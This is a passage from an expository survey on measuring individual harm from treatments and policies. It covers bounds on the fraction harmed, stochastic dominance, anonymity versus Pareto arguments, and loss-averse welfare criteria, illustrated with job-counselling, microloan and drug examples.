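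Covariates can also help doctors choose whom to treat. If only patients without the marker receive the drug, 65 of the 100 survive instead of 60, and the drug harms at most 10 people. But giving each group the treatment with the better average result may still harm some people. Kallus shows that the data can never prove that such a policy makes the wrong choice for anyone, and can prove that it makes no wrong choices only in the same special cases where the bounds meet.

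Data on what people choose for themselves can sometimes narrow the range further, as in an example by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl.

### The French counselling experiment

Kallus applied the bounds to an experiment described in *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers* (Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand, 2014). It involved 43,977 people in France who had recently become unemployed. Caseworkers used software to randomly assign each person to the standard employment service, an intensive counselling programme run by the public service, or a similar programme run by private firms. Advisers in the intensive programmes had no more than 40 clients each and met them weekly, while those in the standard service had about 120 and met them monthly.

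People could turn down the intensive programmes. Only 32 per cent of those assigned to the public programme entered it, and 40 per cent of those assigned to the private one. Behaghel and colleagues estimate that after six months, the public programme had raised the share of its participants who left unemployment for a job by 10.2 percentage points, from a base of around 20 per cent, and the private programme had raised it by 4.5 points. Averaged over everyone assigned, including those who declined, the effects are about 3.3 and 1.8 points, and the difference between these two averages is not statistically significant.

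Kallus counted a person as harmed by a switch from one service to another if she would have found work within six months under the first service but not under the second. The average effect was positive for switches from the standard service to either the public or the private programme, and from the private programme to the public one. Without covariates, the lower bound on the fraction harmed was therefore zero for all three switches. The upper bound for a switch from the standard service would be roughly 20 per cent, since only people who would have found work under that service can be harmed by leaving it.

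When Kallus added the characteristics that the experiment had recorded before assignment, all three lower bounds rose above zero, and so did the lower ends of their confidence intervals. Each switch would therefore have left some people without a job they would otherwise have found, which the overall averages could not show. These characteristics were not very informative and tightened the bounds only somewhat.

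This conclusion holds even if the method misidentifies which groups do worse. The method uses one part of the data to predict which people a switch will hurt on average, and another to measure how they fared. If the predictions are wrong, the group will include people who gain on average or leave out people who lose. Both mistakes lower the estimate of harm, so the lower bound remains valid, apart from chance error. The bound applies only to the population in the experiment, and other job seekers may differ.

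*Treatment Effect Risk* uses the same experiment to examine how large the losses might be. Nobody can identify the worst-affected tenth of people, but their average change is no better than that of any other tenth, including the tenth with the worst predicted effects. In the marker example, the worst-affected half of patients must lose at least 10 percentage points of survival on average, because patients with the marker do. Kallus found that a hypothetical change to the French services would bring a small average benefit but leave a substantial part of the population worse off.

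### Later work, and harm along causal paths

*High Confidence Inference on the Probability an Individual Benefits from Treatment* (Ruiz and Madrid Padilla, 2022) extended the statistical methods to outcomes on any numerical scale. For a randomised experiment, the margin of error depends only on the sample size and the chosen confidence level, so researchers can work out in advance how many people to enrol. The margin also holds for every threshold at once, which lets an analyst see the data before deciding how large a gain or loss should count.

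In September 2026, Yan and colleagues divided harm according to how it comes about. A cancer drug may act on the tumour directly and also affect the patient's health through its toxicity. They define *direct harm* by comparing no drug with a hypothetical case in which the patient takes the drug but has only the toxicity she would have had without it. *Indirect harm* comes from then adding the toxicity that the drug causes. In their example, two halves of a population have these outcomes, where 1 is good and 0 is bad:

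| | No drug | Drug, without the toxicity it causes | Drug, with the toxicity it causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second half | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Everyone ends up as they would have been without the drug, so the total fraction harmed is zero. But the direct effect harms the first half of the population and the indirect effect harms the second half. Both effects pass the dominance test because half the people have an outcome of 1 in every column.

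Yan and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on both kinds of harm, again using covariates to tighten them. Their method needs more than a randomised trial, because no patient takes a drug while keeping the toxicity she would have had without it. To infer the distribution in the middle column, they have to assume that the recorded covariates account for everything that influences both toxicity and health. Comparing distributions was appealing partly because experiments can supply them, but here experiments can do so only with this assumption.

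### Assumptions that give a single figure

Each assumption from the earlier sections replaces the range with a single figure. Monotone treatment response, the assumption that nobody loses, sets the fraction harmed to zero, so it cannot be used to test whether a treatment is harmless. It can still be reasonable when the question is how much people gain. Côté and Wang mention a study of how a smaller health-insurance deductible affects visits to the doctor, and it is hard to see why cheaper visits would make anyone go less often. For the French counselling programmes, the bounds with covariates show that the assumption was false, although the overall averages were consistent with it. It might have seemed just as natural there, since more help should not make it harder to find a job.

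If everyone keeps the same rank under both actions, an action that passes the dominance test harms nobody. Covariates can refute this assumption too. In the marker example, the drug passes for the whole population but harms at least 5 of the 100 patients. Ranks could still be preserved within each marker group, in which case the drug would harm exactly 5.

*Independence* means that a person's outcome under one action gives no information about her outcome under the other. The share of people harmed under this assumption depends on which covariates someone happened to record, so the assumption is not a neutral compromise between the bounds. In the drug example, where the bounds are 0 and 40 per cent, independence across all patients implies that the drug harms 16 per cent of them. If independence instead holds separately among patients with the marker and among those without it, the drug harms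 15 patients in the first group and 3 in the second, or 18 per cent in total. At most one of these figures can be right, and the trial gives no evidence for one over the other.

A weaker assumption is that people who would do well under one action are no less likely than other people to do well under the alternative. Lu and colleagues suggest that where a negative association is unlikely, researchers can use the share harmed under independence as an upper bound. The drug would then harm at most 16 per cent of patients instead of 40. The assumption is plausible if general health largely determines who survives either way, but less so if the drug is most dangerous to the patients who need it least.

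### Hand's paradox

Assuming independence also makes it easier to confuse two questions. A patient wants to know whether she would do better with the treatment than without it. From a trial, she can learn how likely a randomly chosen treated person is to do better than a different, untreated person. Ruiz and Madrid Padilla use separate symbols for the two probabilities because the two are equal only in special cases, such as when each person's potential outcomes are independent of each other.

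A person picked at random under one action can be more likely to do better than worse compared with a person picked at random under another, even if most people are worse off under the first action. This is known as Hand's paradox, after a 1992 paper by the statistician David Hand. In the shift example, suppose the outcomes 1 to 10 are equally common in a large population under the default, and 2 to 11 are equally common under the chosen action. If we pick one person at random under each action, the one under the chosen action does better 55 per cent of the time and worse 36 per cent of the time, and they tie the other 9 per cent. But up to 80 per cent of people may be worse off than they would have been under the default.

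A similar confusion arose over the "D-value", which Eugene Demidenko proposed in 2016. Apart from an adjustment for ties, it compares randomly chosen people in this way. In 2020, Sander Greenland and colleagues argued that hidden causal assumptions had led to mistaken claims about what the D-value means for individual patients. Côté and Wang cite the group's criticism of assuming independence and agree that researchers who rely on such assumptions have overlooked the missing coupling. They suggest that the coupling is easy to forget because the average effect, which most studies report, does not depend on it.

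### What remains unknown if nobody loses

Even if we knew that an action harms nobody, we could not tell from the two distributions how many people it helps by an amount that matters. Côté and Wang imagine a tutoring service whose customers will renew only if their children score at least 10 points higher on tests. Even if the service knows the distribution of scores with and without tutoring, and knows that tutoring never lowers a score, it cannot work out how many customers will renew.

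Côté and Wang show how to find the smallest and largest possible shares of people who gain more than some amount k, given that nobody loses. To find the smallest share, they go through the untreated outcomes from highest to lowest and match each one with the highest remaining treated outcome that is no lower and at most k higher. If there isn't one, they use the highest treated outcome left, since anyone with a lower untreated outcome would also gain more than k from it.

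In one of their examples, there are five equally common outcomes, and a gain counts only if it is greater than 3:

| Outcome without treatment | With treatment, fewest large gains | With treatment, ranks preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 7 | 7 |

Nobody loses in either column, but only one person in five gains more than 3 in the middle column, compared with three in five if ranks are preserved. Three in five is the maximum here, because nobody who starts at 4 or 4.5 can gain more than 3.

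Among harmless couplings, preserving ranks gives the largest share of people who gain something, as the previous section mentioned, but not always the largest share who gain more than a higher threshold. In another example with six outcomes, a third of people gain more than 2 if ranks are preserved, while two thirds do under a different harmless coupling.

A better distribution also does not always guarantee that more people gain. Suppose two people have outcomes of 0 and 5 without treatment, and 3 and 8 with it. If nobody loses, both must gain 3. Now suppose the treatment improves, so that the outcomes with it are 5 and 8. This distribution dominates the previous one, but the person who starts at 5 may now gain nothing while the other gains 8. The share of people sure to gain more than 1 has fallen from all to half.

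## Why dominance does not say who loses

An action can pass the dominance test even when we know who will lose. Suppose we know that Ann would have 10 and Bob 0 under the default, and that Ann would have 0 and Bob 11 under the chosen action. The action passes because the worse-off person has 0 either way and the better-off person has 11 instead of 10, even though Ann loses everything.

This result rests on an ethical principle economists call *anonymity*, which holds that two outcomes are equally good if swapping people's places turns one into the other. The *Pareto principle* instead compares each person's position before and after the change. In the strong form given in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025), a change is an improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The change from (10, 0) to (0, 11) is not a Pareto improvement,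 because Ann is worse off.

### The Suppes-Sen grading principle

The *Suppes-Sen grading principle*, named after Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen, combines the two ideas. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) states that x is at least as good as y under this principle if and only if some reshuffling of the outcomes in x gives everyone at least as much as in y. Reshuffling (0, 11) gives (11, 0). Compared with (10, 0), Ann gets 11 instead of 10 and Bob still gets 0, so the principle ranks (0, 11) above (10, 0).

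For a population of fixed size, this is equivalent to the dominance test. The reshuffling is a harmless coupling, and by Strassen's theorem one exists exactly when the chosen action's distribution dominates. Saposnik (1983), in *On evaluating income distributions*, proved the equivalence for incomes using a condition called rank dominance. It compares the poorest person in one distribution with the poorest in the other, then the second poorest in each, and so on.

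Saposnik also showed that the anonymous principle and the ordinary one pick out the same distributions as best when the set of attainable distributions meets a symmetry condition, which Saposnik calls equal opportunity. If a government that could bring about (0, 11) could just as easily bring about (11, 0), it could improve on (10, 0) without hurting Ann, and would have no excuse for choosing the version that hurts her. Doctors rarely have that choice, because nobody can choose which patients a drug will kill.

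The anonymous principle also requires comparisons between people, whereas the Pareto principle compares Ann only with herself. Reshuffling sets Bob's 11 against Ann's 10, which makes sense only if both numbers are on one scale. In *Some Formal Models of Grading Principles*, Suppes (1966) handled this by having each person rank all the consequences for both people in a single list, treating himself and the other person as equals. For example, he should judge it better for an equally well-off neighbour to receive $1,000 than for himself to receive $50. Suppes could find no adequate formal definition of "better" in such judgements. A common scale is unproblematic for survival, but a regulator who applies the test to a population's pain or well-being is assuming that one exists.

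Suppes was more troubled by how many pairs of outcomes the principle leaves unranked. For example, one outcome might give one person the best consequence and the other person the worst, while a second gives both something in between. The principle does not rank these two outcomes, although the second seemed fairer to Suppes.

### The dispute over anonymity

The usual argument for anonymity is impartiality: if Ann and Bob matter equally, it should make no difference which of them has the 10. Voorhoeve, in *Should Losses Count?*, develops this argument with a case about a queue. On a circular island, 900 people have a disease that worsens steadily and kills after 1,000 days. Treatment halts the decline but cannot reverse it. A driver has to carry the treatment along a one-way coastal road, reaching one more patient each day, and can join that road by either of two routes:

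| Patient | Day of treatment by route Alpha | Day of treatment by route Omega |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 3 |
| Two | 2 | 4 |
| … | … | … |
| Eight Hundred Ninety-Nine | 899 | 901 |
| Nine Hundred | 900 | 2 |

If Omega is the default, switching to Alpha makes Nine Hundred wait 898 days longer and saves everyone else two days. The wait at every place in the queue falls by one day, so the switch passes the dominance test. Voorhoeve thinks Alpha is clearly right. Somebody has to come last, and whoever comes last under Omega is worse off than Nine Hundred would be under Alpha.

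This counts against the *Complaint Model*, an interpretation of T. M. Scanlon's moral theory on which we should choose the option that attracts the smallest individual complaint. A person's complaint grows with the size of her loss and with how badly off she would be. Nine Hundred has by far the largest complaint, so the model requires Omega, even though it makes every place in the queue worse.

A third route, Psi, reaches Nine Hundred on day 1, One on day 2 and so on, with the last patient treated on day 900. The waiting times are the same as Alpha's, in a different order. Nine Hundred can complain that Alpha means a lifetime of debility, when Psi would make each of the others wait only one more day. Voorhoeve replies that the queue has not formed yet, so nobody has a claim to any place in it, and that luck alone determines which places each patient could occupy. We should therefore consider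 only how well off the patient in each place would be, and by that measure Alpha and Psi tie.

Voorhoeve found that people divide over this case, and was unsure about it too. A variant gives a deciding reason not to favour Nine Hundred. In it, One's disease progresses twice as fast after the first day, so the route that treats Nine Hundred first leaves One, who is treated second, as badly off as someone who had waited three days. That route makes one place in the queue worse and none better. Voorhoeve thinks that Nine Hundred has no claim to go first in this variant. Anyone who agrees but still favours Nine Hundred in the tied case has to explain why a huge loss can break a tie but never outweigh a slight worsening of one place.

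Voorhoeve assumes throughout that none of the options is the status quo and that nobody is entitled to anything. This assumption often fails in a test for harm, because the default is what people already have. If the driver had always used Psi and Nine Hundred had come to rely on it, it would no longer be true to reply that the queue has not formed yet. The argument therefore supports the dominance test best when the default is one of several plans that nobody depends on.

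Francis, in *Anonymity and Non-Identity Cases*, argues for anonymity from a claim about future people: if we can create either of two people, it is better to create the one who would have the better life. This holds however slight the difference between the lives, which suggests that if they would be equally good, it does not matter whom we create. So if Ann is at 10 and Bob is at 0, replacing them with two strangers at the same levels gives an equally good result. Replacing the strangers with Bob at 10 and Ann at 0 does too. If being equally good is transitive, it makes no difference whether Ann or Bob has the 10. Francis accepts that someone who finds this conclusion incredible could instead reject transitivity, or hold that how two populations compare depends on which other options are available.

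Frances Kamm rejects the anonymous principle because of cases like this one, which Voorhoeve reports. After a shipwreck, Ann and Bob will both drown without help, and we can reach only one of them. Charlize can swim ashore but will catch a nasty cold. If we go to Bob, we can pick up Charlize on the way and spare her the cold. The principle requires us to save Bob, since one person dies either way and Charlize is better off if we save him. Kamm thinks that Charlize's cold is too trivial to decide which of the two lives, and that we should toss a coin.

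Dominance gives an even odder result here when used as a test for harm. If saving Ann is the default, saving Bob passes the test even though Ann dies. If saving Bob is the default, saving Ann fails only because Charlize catches a cold, not because Bob dies.

Fish (2018), in *Against Anonymous Pareto*, argues that the reasons people find the ordinary Pareto principle compelling are reasons to doubt the anonymous one. A Pareto improvement has no moral downside, because there is nobody on whose behalf we could object to it. When Bob gets 11 and Ann loses 10, we can object on Ann's behalf, and Bob's gain does not answer that objection. Fish also rejects the step from equal concern to anonymity. Giving Bob 11 is better than giving Bob 10, and Bob's good counts as much as Ann's. Fish denies that it follows that giving Bob 11 is better than giving Ann 10, because people are owed due consideration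 as well as equal consideration.

Much of this dispute is about which outcome is better, but an action can harm someone even if its overall outcome is equally good or better. Even a reader convinced by Voorhoeve and Francis could say that the chosen action harms Ann and that Bob's gain justifies it. The arguments for anonymity therefore support using dominance to choose policies more strongly than they support using it to certify policies as harmless.

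The difference matters in practice for taxes and benefits, where we can observe the coupling by comparing each household's income before and after them. Higgins and Lustig (2013) warned that the income distribution after taxes and benefits can dominate the one before even when some of the poor become substantially poorer. Their later paper, *Can a Poverty-Reducing and Progressive Tax and Transfer System Hurt the Poor?* (2016), examined 17 developing countries. In 15, the system as a whole was progressive and reduced poverty, but in ten of those 15, at least a quarter of the poor paid more in taxes than they received in transfers.

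### Small losses that add up

Some people object that anonymity lets small gains to many outweigh a very large loss to one. Francis discusses a case of Derek Parfit's that can be put as follows. Ann is at level 100, and 99 other people are at levels 1 to 99, one at each level. A change drops Ann to level 1 and moves everyone else up one level. The distribution stays the same, so by anonymity the change makes things neither better nor worse.

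Francis replies by breaking the change into swaps between two people. Ann first trades places with the person at level 99, then with the person at level 98, and so on down. After 99 swaps she is at level 1 and everyone else has gained one level. In each swap Ann loses one level and one other person gains one, so no single swap sets many small gains against a large loss. If each swap leaves things equally good, then, given transitivity, so does the whole series.

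The same series is a warning to an authority that tests its reforms one at a time. Each of the 99 swaps passes the dominance test and takes one unit from one person in 100, and that person is Ann every time. Comparing the final result with the original default would not help, because dominance is transitive: if every step passes, the whole series does too. A rule that nobody may lose more than 1 in any single reform would not protect her either, unless it counted her losses from where she started. No series of passing changes can take anyone below the worst outcome under the original default, but Ann ends up at that worst outcome.

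### What the distributions reveal about losers

The two distributions don't identify who loses, but they can rule out anyone whose outcome under the default is no better than the worst outcome of the chosen action, such as the patients who would die without the drug.

Kaji and Cao (2025), in *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, extend this reasoning to groups. They rank people by their outcomes under the default, with U running from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and ask how much the people between ranks a and b gain or lose on average. The lowest possible figure comes from giving those people the worst outcomes that the chosen action produces:

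E[Y1 − Y0 | a < U < b] ≥ (1/(b − a)) ∫ [Q1(u − a) − Q0(u)] du,

where the integral runs from a to b. The highest possible figure comes from giving them the best outcomes instead. Some coupling reaches each bound, so the distributions alone cannot narrow the range any further. For the shift from 1–100 to 2–101, the bounds for three groups of ten people are:

| Outcomes under the default | Lowest possible average change | Highest possible average change |
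|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | +1 | +91 |
| 46 to 55 | −44 | +46 |
| 91 to 100 | −89 | +1 |

For the bottom group, where a is 0, the lower bound is the average of Q1(u) − Q0(u) up to rank b, and dominance ensures that this difference is never negative. So if an action passes the test, the people who would be worst off under the default cannot lose on average, whatever b we choose and even if people change rank. Individual members of the group can still lose. In the bottom group of ten, for example, the people who would have had 1 and 2 could move to 10 and 11 while each of the other eight loses 1.

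When an action fails the test, we can sometimes identify who loses from the distributions. In one of Kaji and Cao's examples, outcomes are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 under the default, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 under the chosen action. The average rises but the top of the distribution falls. Among the 30 per cent who would do worst under the default, at least 80 per cent must gain, and among the 10 per cent who would do best, at least about 80 per cent must lose.

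Kaji and Cao applied their bounds to an experiment with small loans in rural Ethiopia between 2003 and 2006. The organisers had randomly assigned 34 local districts to have access to the loans and 33 to be controls. On average, access raised the value of a household's livestock by an estimated 226.50 birr (about $26), but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −12.43 to 469.69, so the data did not rule out an average loss.

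The results were clearer for the poorer households. About 17 per cent of households in both groups had no livestock, and those who would have had none without the loans could not lose any. For every group from the poorest 27 per cent to almost the whole population, the confidence interval for the average effect lay entirely above zero. Kaji and Cao suggest that a few owners of very large herds made the overall average too noisy to interpret. An analyst who looked only at that average would have missed the evidence that the poor gained.

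These groups are defined by an outcome that nobody observes for people who were offered the loans. The bounds therefore describe how the poor fared as a group, but do not identify which households gained or lost.

Carneiro, Hansen and Heckman (2002), in *Removing the Veil of Ignorance*, object to the habit in welfare economics of treating each person's position as irrelevant. They use more than the two distributions to estimate which people a policy affects, where those people stood in the earlier distribution and how much they gain. With these methods, they found that two proposed reforms of American education would benefit the middle class and not the poor.

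### Dominance within groups

A regulator who worries about hidden losers can run the dominance test separately for each group of people. If the chosen action passes in every group, it also passes overall. Each overall curve is an average of the group curves, weighted by the groups' shares of the population, so if F1 is no higher than F0 in every group, it is also no higher in the average. The groups must be fixed before anyone acts, so that their shares are the same under both actions.

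A pass overall does not guarantee a pass in each group, as the blood-marker example showed. Even a pass in one complete set of groups can hide a failure in another. Suppose that the drug again raises survival from 40 to 60 in every 100 patients, who now divide by sex and age like this:

| Patients | Survive without the drug | Survive with the drug | Dominance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 younger men | 8 | 18 | Passes |
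| 25 older men | 12 | 12 | Passes |
| 25 younger women | 5 | 20 | Passes |
| 25 older women | 15 | 10 | Fails |
| All 50 men | 20 | 30 | Passes |
| All 50 women | 20 | 30 | Passes |
| All 50 younger patients | 13 | 38 | Passes |
| All 50 older patients | 27 | 22 | Fails |

The drug would pass the test for both men and women in a trial that recorded only sex, but fail for older patients in one that recorded only age. A trial would have to record both to show that the failure is among older women, at least five of whom would survive without the drug but die with it.

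A doctor could give one of these women three different estimates of her chances, depending on how she is described. Her chance of survival is 40 per cent without the drug and 60 per cent with it as a woman, 54 per cent without and 44 per cent with it as an older patient, and 60 per cent without and 40 per cent with it as an older woman. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that the Pareto principle has this problem whenever we apply it to people's prospects, because a person's prospects can depend on how we pick her out. Unless we restrict the acceptable descriptions, the principle gives inconsistent results. In medicine it is natural to prefer the most detailed description available, but the available detail depends on what somebody thought to record.

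Dividing the groups more finely makes the test stricter, since a pass in all the smaller groups implies a pass in the larger ones. If each group contained only one person, a pass would mean that each person's Y1 is at least as high as her Y0, so the action harms nobody. No experiment can divide people that finely, because each group needs some people who receive the drug and some who do not. Patients who look alike may also respond differently, so the drug may kill some of the older men even though it leaves their survival rate unchanged.

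It matters which groups the losers come from, as well as how many there are. Beckers and colleagues imagine two policies that each do the same amount of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Most people would feel quite differently about the two policies if one harmed only members of a particular poor minority and the other harmed people effectively at random. Under their proposal, the analyst first lists the groups that a policy must not single out. She then adds up the harm to individuals and adds a penalty if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population average by more than a set amount. A listed group could be the residents of a neighbourhood in the path of a new freeway, or even a single person. Their measure of harm depends on counterfactuals, so it cannot be estimated from a trial alone. Testing for dominance within each listed group would serve a similar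 purpose, using only distributions that a trial can estimate.

### When each person's prospects improve but the total does not

So far the groups have divided up a population. When the distributions describe each person's chances instead, an action can pass for every individual and still fail for the total. Suppose that one toss of a fair coin determines how Ann and Bob fare, and that the action affects only Ann:

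| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann under the default | 0 | 5 |
| Ann under the chosen action | 10 | 0 |
| Bob under either action | 10 | 0 |
| Total under the default | 10 | 5 |
| Total under the chosen action | 20 | 0 |

The chosen action dominates the default for Ann, because her chance of having at least 5 is one half either way and her chance of having 10 rises from zero to one half. Bob's prospects do not change. But neither action dominates the other for the total. The chosen action could bring the total to 20, which the default never does, but it could also bring it to 0, while the default guarantees at least 5.

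Under the default, Ann gets something exactly when Bob has nothing, while under the chosen action they do well or badly together. Neither person's own distribution shows how their outcomes are correlated, so an official who checks each person's prospects separately will approve the action. An official who applies the dominance test to total welfare will reject it, even though the choice does not affect Bob's welfare. If a second, independent coin determined Bob's welfare, the action would pass the test on total welfare too.

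## Second-order dominance and dominance with loss aversion

First-order dominance requires agreement among everyone who prefers more to less, including people who enjoy a gamble. More actions pass if we require agreement only among those who dislike risk. Suppose the default gives a person 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the chosen action gives her 5 for certain. First-order dominance fails, because the default offers an even chance of 10 and the chosen action offers none. But the average is 5 either way, so anyone who dislikes risk would prefer the certain 5.

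*Second-order dominance* compares the areas under the two distribution curves. The chosen action has it over the default if, at every level y,

∫ F1(t) dt ≤ ∫ F0(t) dt,

where both integrals run from the lowest possible outcome up to y. The area under a curve up to y equals the average shortfall below y, with people at or above y counting as zero. If y is a poverty line, it is the average amount by which people fall short of the line. In the example, the shortfalls are:

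| Level y | Average shortfall under the default | Average shortfall under the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |

Above 10 both shortfalls grow at the same rate, so second-order dominance holds.

First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, because a curve that is never higher cannot have a larger area under it. Under second-order dominance, the chosen action still cannot have a lower average than the default or produce an outcome worse than the default's worst. But it can raise the chance of falling below a particular threshold. Someone who needs 8 to pay for an operation has an even chance of getting that much under the default and no chance under the chosen action.

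The weaker test still rejects some actions that look like obvious improvements. In Tarsney's rescue example, switching to the chance of saving 1,000 lives fails this test too, because it slightly raises the chance of saving nobody.

### Agreement among risk-averse evaluators

A risk-averse evaluator has a concave utility function, so each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before. Two 1969 papers, one by Josef Hadar and William Russell and the other by Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy, connected second-order dominance to these evaluators. Second-order dominance holds exactly when every expected-utility maximiser with a non-decreasing, concave utility function weakly prefers the chosen action. The survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* traces forms of stochastic dominance back to 1932, but dates its development and wide use to 1969 and 1970.

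To see why the equivalence holds, consider an evaluator who values every unit equally up to some level t and places no value on units beyond it. Her expected utility is t minus the average shortfall below t. If all risk-averse evaluators weakly prefer the chosen action, she does too, for every t. The average shortfall below t is therefore never larger under the chosen action, which is the condition on areas.

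For the converse, we can build any risk-averse evaluator out of these simple ones. Suppose someone values the first 5 units at 3 each, the next 5 at 1 each, and any further units at nothing. Her utility equals that of an evaluator who stops caring at 10, plus twice that of an evaluator who stops caring at 5. For any finite list of outcomes, every non-decreasing concave utility function is a sum of this kind, with no negative weights, plus a constant. So if none of the simple evaluators objects to the chosen action, no risk-averse evaluator does either.

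### Mean-preserving spreads

In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) considered four plausible definitions of when a random variable Y is "more variable" than another, X: Y is X plus random noise, every risk-averse person prefers X to Y, Y has more weight in its tails, or Y has a higher variance. They showed that the first three definitions are equivalent when X and Y have the same mean.

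The third answer involves a *mean-preserving spread*, which moves probability from the middle of a distribution outwards without changing the average. For example, a certain 5 might become an even chance of 0 or 10. If the chosen action and the default have the same average outcome, the chosen action second-order dominates the default exactly when mean-preserving spreads can turn its distribution into the default's.

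Ranking actions by variance can give a different result from second-order dominance. Suppose the default gives 3 or 13 with equal probability, while the chosen action gives 10 four times in five and 0 otherwise. Both average 8, and the chosen action has the smaller standard deviation (4 instead of 5). But it fails the second-order test because it can give 0, while the default never gives less than 3. Someone sufficiently afraid of getting 0 would keep the default.

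### The coupling that second-order dominance guarantees

Strassen's theorem has a counterpart for second-order dominance, which holds exactly when some coupling satisfies

E[Y0 | Y1] ≤ Y1.

In other words, we can match outcomes under the two actions so that the people who would get any given outcome under the chosen action would average no more than that outcome under the default. When the two means are equal, they would average exactly that outcome, so the default is the chosen action plus noise that averages zero.

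One direction is easy to prove. If such a coupling exists, then for any non-decreasing concave utility function v,

E[v(Y0)] = E[E[v(Y0) | Y1]] ≤ E[v(E[Y0 | Y1])] ≤ E[v(Y1)].

The first inequality holds because a risk-averse evaluator weakly prefers the average of a gamble to the gamble itself. The second holds because that average is no higher than Y1.

This condition is much weaker than requiring a coupling that harms nobody. In the example where the chosen action gives everyone a certain 5, half of the people would have had 10 under the default and the other half would have had 0. They average 5 under the default, so the condition holds. Only one coupling is possible, since everyone has the same outcome under the chosen action, so we know that exactly half of the people lose 5 even though the action passes the second-order test.

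The share of people who must lose can be arbitrarily close to 100%. Suppose that under the default, 99 of every 100 people have 10 and one has 0, while the chosen action gives everyone 9.9. The average does not change, and every risk-averse evaluator weakly prefers the chosen action. But 99 people are certain to lose 0.1 each, even if many of them might think that loss is fair because it rescues the last person.

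If second-order dominance holds but first-order dominance does not, somebody is worse off under every coupling, because a coupling that harms nobody exists only under first-order dominance. Kaji and Cao's example with normal distributions, from the previous section, is such a case. The chosen action has the higher mean and the smaller standard deviation, which is enough for second-order dominance between normal distributions. The largest gap F1(y) − F0(y) is about 0.09, so at least about 9 per cent of people must lose.

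### Less risk for a person, less inequality for a population

When the distributions describe one person's prospects, second-order dominance means that the chosen action exposes her to less risk without lowering her average. The certain 5 works like insurance. If she is risk-averse and knows only the probabilities, she would agree to it in advance, and it seems odd to say that the insurer harmed her whenever she would have got 10. Sarvet and Stensrud's definition supports this view, since her expected utility does not fall and so there is no interventionist harm. But this relies on her being risk-averse, and if she needs 8 for an operation, the insurance takes away her only chance of having it.

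The economist Anthony Atkinson pointed out in 1970 that the same mathematics applies to inequality. Suppose Ann has 10 and Bob has 0, and the chosen action takes 5 from Ann and gives it to Bob. A risk-averse person who did not know whether she was Ann or Bob would approve. But Ann knows who she is, and she loses half of what she has. Most people who support this transfer would probably acknowledge her loss and say that Bob's gain justifies it.

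Economists often check for second-order dominance with *generalised Lorenz curves*. At each q, the curve gives the total income of the poorest share q of the population, divided by the size of the whole population. This equals the area under the quantile function, ∫ Q(u) du, from 0 to q. Marx (2020), in *Sharp Bounds in the Latent Index Selection Model*, defines second-order dominance as requiring the chosen action's curve to be at least as high as the other action's at every q, and notes that this is equivalent to the condition on areas under F1 and F0.

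For example, suppose four people have incomes of 2, 4, 10 and 24 under the default, and that the incomes under the chosen action are 4, 6, 12 and 18:

| Group | Total income under the default | Total income under the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest person | 2 | 4 |
| Poorest two | 6 | 10 |
| Poorest three | 16 | 22 |
| All four | 40 | 40 |

The chosen action passes, although whoever would have had 24 must lose at least 6.

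The two people who would have had 2 and 4 under the default will have at least 10 between them under the chosen action, even if they are no longer the poorest two, because no two incomes under that action add up to less. More generally, Kaji and Cao's bounds imply that for the people who would be worst off under the default, up to any rank b, the lowest possible average change is the gap between the two generalised Lorenz curves at b, divided by b. Second-order dominance therefore holds exactly when the two distributions guarantee that no such group loses on average.

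This protects against harm, but only for groups counted up from the bottom of the default distribution. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) gives possible harm to vulnerable groups as a reason for planners to be risk-averse, but it also assumes anonymity, which it defends as impartiality. Its planner therefore protects whoever ends up at the bottom. If disabled people would have had middle incomes under the default, a policy could make all of them poorer and still satisfy the planner.

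### The need for a cardinal scale

First-order dominance requires only a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. Second-order dominance also requires a *cardinal* scale, which measures how far apart the outcomes are. Such a scale is fairly easy to construct for money but harder for health.

In the example of the new drug, with surgery as the default, 40 of every 100 patients die with the drug, 30 survive with a disability and 30 recover fully. After surgery, 50 die, 5 survive with a disability and 45 recover fully. Death counts as 0, full recovery as 1 and survival with a disability as d. The average shortfall below d is 0.4d with the drug and 0.5d after surgery, so the drug does better on this measure. The average shortfall below full recovery is 0.7 − 0.3d with the drug and 0.55 − 0.05d after surgery. The drug therefore passes the second-order test if d is at least 0.6, and fails otherwise.

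We cannot learn d from the trial. A regulator could ask patients, but they may disagree. If the scale already measures how good each outcome is for the patient, it is also unclear why an evaluator should be risk-averse about this quantity as well.

### Loss aversion-sensitive dominance

Second-order dominance does not account for whether a given person gains or loses. *Loss Aversion and the Welfare Ranking of Policy Interventions* (Firpo, Galvao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a criterion that ranks policies by the gains and losses they cause. *Loss aversion* means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. *Ranking Policies Under Loss Aversion and Inequality Aversion* (Kobus, Kurek and Parker, 2025) cites a survey in eight European countries in which people, on average, gave losses about twice as much weight as gains.

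Policymakers might be loss-averse because voters are, or because they accept the maxim "first, do no harm". A later version of *Loss aversion and the welfare ranking of policy interventions* links the maxim to American and European authorities' refusal to let researchers deliberately infect volunteers in Covid-19 vaccine trials. The authorities weighed possible harm to a few volunteers more heavily than the benefits of an earlier vaccine for many people.

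Let X be the change in a person's outcome, Y1 − Y0. An evaluator assigns each change a value v(x), and ranks policies by the average value. Firpo and colleagues consider every function v with these properties:

- Losses have a value of zero or less, and gains have a value of zero or more.
- A higher x never has a lower value.
- The slope of v at a loss of x is at least as steep as its slope at a gain of x.

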